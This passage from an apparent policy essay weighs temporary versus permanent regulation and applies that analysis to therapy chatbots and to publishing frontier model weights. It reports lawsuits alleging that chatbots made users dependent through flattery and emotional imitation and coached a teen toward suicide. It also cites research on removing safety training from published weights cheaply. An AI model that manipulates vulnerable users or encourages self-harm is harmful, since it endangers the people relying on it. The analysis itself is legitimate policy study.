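|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for piano rolls | Until Congress acted | About 1 year | None | Roll makers | Congress |
| No payment for cable retransmission | Until Congress acted | About 10 years | None | Cable companies | Congress |
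| Exemption for data services | Temporarily | 43 years so far | Kept in 1988 and 1997 | Internet providers and users | FCC |
| FDA draft policy on software | Temporarily | 18 years | Revised in 1989 | Software makers | FDA |
| Section 230 | No end date | 30 years so far | Not needed | Websites and users | Congress, and courts in part |
| Ban on taxing internet access | 3 years | 28 years so far, now permanent | Eight | Providers and customers | Congress |
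| Ban on spaceflight safety rules | 8 years | 22 years so far | At least four | Spaceflight companies | Congress |
| Delay before Colorado's AI duties | 21 months | 31 months, then weaker duties | Two | Businesses using AI | State legislature |
| Delay before EU duties on stand-alone high-risk AI | 2 years | 3 years and 4 months planned | One | AI providers | EU legislators |
| Utah's trial of non-lawyer legal services | 2 years | 7 years planned | One | Firms in the trial | Utah Supreme Court |
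| Utah's 2024 AI statute | 1 year | 3 years and 2 months planned | One | Customers and the state's AI office | State legislature |
| Ban on funding embryo research | 1 year | 30 years so far | Yearly | Opponents of the research | Congress |
| Ban on FDA review of embryo editing | 1 year | 11 years so far | Yearly | Opponents of embryo editing | Congress |
| Assault weapons ban | 10 years | 10 years | None | Supporters of gun control | Congress |
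| Ban on most commercial drones | Until a general rule | 9½ years | None | Pilots worried about collisions | FAA |
| EU halt on new modified crops | Until new labelling rules | 5½ years | None | Opponents of modified crops | Commission and member states |
| EU modified-crop rules for gene editing | No end date | 8 years so far, about 10 expected | None | Opponents of gene editing | EU legislators |
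| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Until OpenAI complied | 4 weeks | None | Users worried about privacy | Data protection authority |
| Virginia's facial recognition ban | Until a new statute | 1 year | None | People whom police might misidentify | State legislature |
| New Orleans's facial recognition ban | No end date | 19 months | None | People whom police might misidentify | City council |
| California's body-camera ban | 3 years | 3 years | None | People whom police might misidentify | State legislature |

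Ten of these rules and delays had a fixed end date, and eight ran past it or will. Only the assault weapons ban and California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras ended on time. Both were restrictions, and their opponents only had to prevent a renewal vote or win one.

The list is heavily biased towards rules that lasted, so it does not show that 80% of temporary rules outlast their end dates. People write about a "temporary" rule that survives for 40 years and forget one that ends quietly after two. Long-lasting rules are also easier to come across because they are in force for more years. Suppose that each year a government adopts nine rules that last one year and one rule that lasts 20 years. On a typical day, nine short rules and 20 long ones are in force, so about 69% of the rules in force are long-lasting, compared with only 10% of the rules adopted.

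The FCC's exemptions are a small example of this bias. By 1988 the agency had ended several of the temporary exemptions it created in 1983, but the one that survived became famous. Someone who studied only that exemption would conclude that the agency could not end temporary rules.

The list is also somewhat biased in the other direction, since it includes Virginia, New Orleans and Italy precisely because their restrictions ended quickly. It is therefore useful for seeing why rules last, but not for estimating how often they do. A better sample would include every temporary rule that one legislature or agency adopted in a given period. The state sunset reviews come closer to this, although they mostly covered established agencies.

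### A checklist for r and s

A regulator needs estimates only precise enough to choose between rules. In the worked example, if r exceeds about 0.44, permission is better than a ban that yields no information. If r is probably between 0.1 and 0.3, the regulator can choose the ban without refining the estimate. If it is between 0.3 and 0.7, a small trial may be safer, or the regulator could try to raise r, for example by requiring developers to be able to switch the product off.

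To estimate r, the regulator can ask:

- Who would have to agree to stop a harmful use? An agency that already has clear power can usually act faster than a legislature.
- Who would lose money or a service if the use ended in one year, and who would in five years? If the second group is much larger, r will probably fall over time.
- Can the developer switch the product off, or will other people have copies?
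- Will the agency receive reports of harm and have staff who can understand them?
- Could a court ruling or a broader statute, such as Section 230, protect the use even after officials want to stop it?

To estimate s, the regulator can ask:

- Does the ban end automatically, or does someone have to win a vote to end it?
- Who profits from the ban, and would officials take the blame if they lifted it and something went wrong?
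- Are the people who want the ban lifted organised? Drone makers and police forces were, but patients who might benefit from a product they have never heard of usually are not.
- Who will produce evidence that the ban is needless, and would officials accept evidence from another state or country?
- Would companies and researchers come back if the ban ended?

The regulator should estimate u, the chance that a needed ban ends, along with s, because a rule that is easy to lift for good reasons is often easy to lift for bad ones. Requiring officials to publish their evidence before lifting a ban may lower u, but it will also lower s if they are slow to produce that evidence.

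## Two AI uses worked through

A regulator with rough estimates of r and s can use them to choose a rule. The rule is likely to differ between chatbots for therapy or companionship, which a developer can usually switch off, and advanced models published for anyone to download, which the developer cannot take back. For either use, the regulator can find out what law already applies, estimate how bad each mistake would be, choose a default, decide whether to add an end date or a trial, and then announce what evidence would change the rule.

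### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Where no statute covers therapy and companion chatbots, general law applies, and families have used it to sue. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company designed its chatbots to make him dependent on them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of her claims proceed and, at that early stage, rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

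Character.AI and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in principle to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). Like Clearview's settlement, these settlements created no precedent.

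In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, in which case a court would still have to decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

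In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 such cases against OpenAI (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

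States have sued too, starting with Florida in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. The complaints also cite flattery and imitation of human emotion as ways of making users dependent.

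Lawsuits may have changed how companies behave even before any final judgment. In 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But legislators were also considering new laws at the time, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and mentions high development costs. Anyone it harmed now has to compete with its other creditors for payment, a weakness of liability that Shavell identified. The bankruptcy also put users' private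 conversations up for sale, and attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. In December the company announced a buyer and said the sale would exclude under-18s' accounts and data.

### What a wrong ban or a wrong permission would cost

Wrongly permitting this use could lead to deaths. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot helped most of them, so lawsuits cannot show how many deaths the permission caused. Because so many people have these conversations, a small change in how the chatbot responds could do a great deal of good or harm.

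A wrong ban would deprive people of a treatment that works. The best evidence comes from Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built specifically for therapy. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by 51% on average among people who used Therabot, much more than among those on the waiting list.

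But staff monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting no help. The trial shows that a carefully built chatbot with human supervision can help, but it provides little evidence about unsupervised chatbots.

The evidence on companionship is weaker. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in 2025 in which 981 people used ChatGPT. By the end, the heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

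Neither trial could detect an effect on suicide. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a month-long trial with a few hundred people will almost certainly record no deaths, whether the chatbot raises or lowers the risk. Regulators can learn about this harm only if the chatbot is widely used and someone collects the reports.

### What Illinois, Utah and California chose

Illinois chose a restrictive default in August 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and, with some conditions, for notes, but they may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states". The act took effect as soon as it became law, so opponents had no time to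 weaken it beforehand.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Both chambers passed the act unanimously, according to IDFPR (2025), and the state's social workers' association supported it. The state acknowledged in IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that one of its reasons was to protect the jobs of licensed therapists. Nevada passed a similar ban the same year, with fines of up to $15,000, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

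The ban is easy to get around because it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The Daily Herald reported that enforcement relies on complaints and that it is unclear whether a company could comply just by adding a disclaimer. The Associated Press found in September 2025 that Earkick, a mental health app, had dropped the word "counselor" from its description and now called itself a chatbot for self-care.

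The Illinois ban is also a poor match for the alleged harms. It prohibits the kind of product that did well in a clinical trial. ChatGPT and Character.AI, which families blame for deaths in their lawsuits, are not sold as therapy, so the ban leaves them mostly to general law. It does cover a company whose chatbot claims to be a therapist.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) instead let companies offer therapy chatbots under certain conditions. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a person first uses it, when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask. Companies may not sell users' health information or use what users type to target advertising. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation.

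The Utah law also gives companies a defence if the state accuses them of unlicensed or unprofessional practice. To qualify, a company must file a safety policy and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, and how the company tests that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a human. That is a high standard, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to check the tests. Companies that don't want the defence don't need a policy.

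The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies that operate one must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that whether the law covers a general-purpose chatbot may depend on subjective judgements.

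In the same session, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). He feared the bill could amount to a complete ban for minors.

Less than a year later he signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It requires time limits for minors and alerts to parents when a child seems at risk of self-harm. From July 2027, companies must also assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must pay for independent audits (CalMatters, 2026). The attorney general can see an audit report only by requesting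 it for cause, and must keep it confidential, so parents and outside researchers will learn little from the audits.

The legislature passed Adam's Law by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. California's first statute had not become entrenched, perhaps because a mild rule creates few defenders and a widely reported death kept attention on the issue. OpenAI may also find audits easier to afford than smaller competitors do.

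| Place | Main rule | Who enforces it | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | State licensing department | None |
| Utah | Disclosure, privacy and limits on advertising | State consumer agency | Safety tests, if the company wants the legal defence |
| California, 2025 law | Disclosure and a suicide protocol | Injured users | Yearly counts of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
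| California, Adam's Law | Extra protections for minors | Prosecutors, and children or parents | Risk assessments and independent audits |
| States without a chatbot statute | General law | Victims and attorneys general | Whatever comes out in court |

None of the four statutes ends on a set date. The number of crisis referrals is also a poor measure of safety, because it rises both when more users are in danger and when a company gets better at noticing them.

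### Choosing a rule for therapy and companion chatbots

The chance (r) of stopping a harmful chatbot is fairly high, but users' attachment lowers it. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Many users were so distressed that the company restored the feature for existing customers the next month. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users were fond of, and brought it back for paying customers within days.

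If r is 0.8 in the worked example, permission is better than an uninformative ban when k, the chance that the facts about harm come out, exceeds about 0.56. Lawsuits alone may not get k that high, so companies should have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their chatbots, as carmakers report crashes that involve automated driving. Adam's Law includes a mechanism for reporting incidents, according to its sponsors. It would be more useful if it also covered adults and published incident totals.

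For adults, a permissive default with disclosure, a crisis protocol and such reports therefore seems better than a ban. The case for restriction is stronger for children, because they are less able to judge the product and its effects on their development may appear slowly. The default rule could require a company to pass an audit before offering a companion chatbot to minors, rather than let it arrange the audit itself and keep the results private.

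Illinois could keep its ban but allow supervised trials of therapy chatbots, and end the ban after three years unless the legislature votes to renew it. The act has no explicit exception for research, so therapists in the state may be unable to take part in a trial like Therabot's. Human review in these trials should decrease in stages, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, but a chatbot should have to reach a published score before each stage. If the ban lapsed, older licensing law might still apply to therapy chatbots. Utah's legislators apparently thought such law could apply, since they gave companies a defence against it.

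The best argument for Illinois's choice is that therapy already has a restrictive default. A person needs a licence to treat depression because patients in distress can't easily judge who is competent, and it is odd to demand less of software that could treat millions. The ban also restricts patients less than it seems, since they can still talk to a general chatbot or use a self-help app. The argument would be stronger if a company could get permission to sell its product by proving it safe. Illinois's act gives nobody the power to approve a therapy chatbot, so even a company with excellent evidence has to persuade the legislature to change the law.

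Illinois should relax its ban if a trial in which no staff read the messages finds that patients clearly improve and have no more crises than similar patients seeing therapists. States that permit therapy chatbots should restrict them if outside testers find that new versions often mishandle conversations about suicide, or if injury reports rise faster than use.

### State laws on frontier models

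Three state legislatures have passed bills aimed specifically at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three.

These laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their strictest duties apply only to developers with high revenue. Those developers must publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, which California's law defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

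| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes |
| Filings with the state on the developer's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

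None of the three laws requires approval before release. An earlier version of New York's bill would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. The laws' direct effect on safety therefore depends on whether developers follow their own plans, and only Illinois would have an independent party check that they do.

Reporting works fairly well for a model that runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can see how people use it and block dangerous uses. It works much worse once people can download the model. The developer may never hear about an incident, and if nobody can withdraw the model, a report within 72 hours allows no faster action than one after 15 days. Most incidents that the state laws cover also involve actual harm. The House draft of June 2026 would have covered some incidents before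 anyone was hurt, but its three-year freeze on state laws would have mainly affected these three.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model, modify it and pass it on. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online.

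The safeguards a developer trains into a model don't reliably last after its release. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried a more durable method by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting model resisted learning the subject through extensive further training, but could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

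The state laws require large developers to plan how to protect weights from theft, but let them publish the same weights. For a regulator, theft and publication have much the same effect on r.

### How irreversibility changes the break-even point

The worked example shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a model is safe. With the same payoffs over two periods, a safe model is worth 20 in total. A harmful one costs 30 in the first period and another 30 × (1 − r) in the second. Release is therefore worth

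20p − 30 × (1 − p) × (2 − r).

If the developer can fully withdraw the model, r is 1 and the value is 50p − 30, which is positive when p exceeds 0.60. If nobody can withdraw it, r is 0 and the value is 80p − 60, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.75.

| Chance of stopping a harmful model (r) | Release beats an uninformative ban if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
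| 0 | 0.75 |

These payoffs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. Whatever the payoffs, irreversibility doubles the odds of safety that a release needs when there are two periods, here from 3:2 to 3:1. The gap grows if the model stays in use longer. Over ten periods, a release that the developer can withdraw is worthwhile when p exceeds about 0.23, because a safe model has more time to produce benefits and a harmful one still does only one period of damage. The threshold for an irreversible release stays at 0.75.

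Waiting is worth more if researchers can learn the facts while the weights stay private. Suppose they can, and there is a 0.9 probability that the regulator then allows the release of a safe model. Waiting is worth 9p, so publishing the weights immediately is better only when p exceeds about 0.85.

The real value of r for published weights is probably slightly above zero. Websites can stop hosting a dangerous model, which would deter casual users, and many people will switch to newer models anyway. But someone planning an attack would have no reason to give up the dangerous model.

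### Choosing a rule for publishing weights

A permissive default with incident reports is reasonable for most models that stay on a developer's computers. The default should be restrictive for releasing the weights of the most capable models. The developer could first offer the model through its own service for several months, then let outside experts remove the safeguards from copies of it and test them. Hosted use alone would not be enough, because it does not show what people could do with a modified copy. The federal government's voluntary reviews already take place before release, which is the only useful time to test a model whose weights will be public.

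An end date is riskier for an approval requirement on releasing model weights than for most restrictions. If a ban on therapy chatbots lapsed by accident, the legislature could restore it a month later with little lasting harm. But a developer could publish weights on the first day after a lapse, and no later law could undo that. Legislators should therefore set deadlines for decisions about individual models and leave the approval requirement itself in force. The law could require an agency that misses a deadline to explain the delay publicly, so that it could not block a safe model just by doing nothing.

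The best argument for letting developers publish weights is that a restriction may prevent very little harm. If a foreign company has already published a similar model, attackers can use that one. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, found too little evidence to justify restricting published weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. In the example, if two thirds of the harm would happen anyway, the loss from publishing a dangerous model is only 10 per period, and the break-even probability falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

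But by the same reasoning, the benefits are smaller, because honest users can download the foreign model too. The argument is strongest for models that are less capable than the best ones already available, and weakest for a model that can do something new.

Supporters of publishing also argue that open weights, unlike a hosted service, let hospitals run a model without sending patients' data to another company, let researchers study how it works, and reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. At p = 0.7 and r = 0.8, a hosted model is worth 3.2 in the example, while publishing the weights is worth −4. To make up the difference, a safe model would have to be worth about 51% more per period with open weights than as a hosted service. At p = 0.9, it would have to be worth only about 13% more. An advantage of that size is quite plausible, so a regulator who is fairly confident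 that a model is safe should let its developer publish it.

The restriction should loosen if developers find safeguards that survive determined attempts to remove them, or if comparable weights become available elsewhere and no serious harm follows. It should tighten if tests show that a modified model gives amateurs substantial help, beyond what they could get from existing tools, with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Regulators would need that evidence before the developer published the weights, because incident reports after release could only inform decisions about later models.
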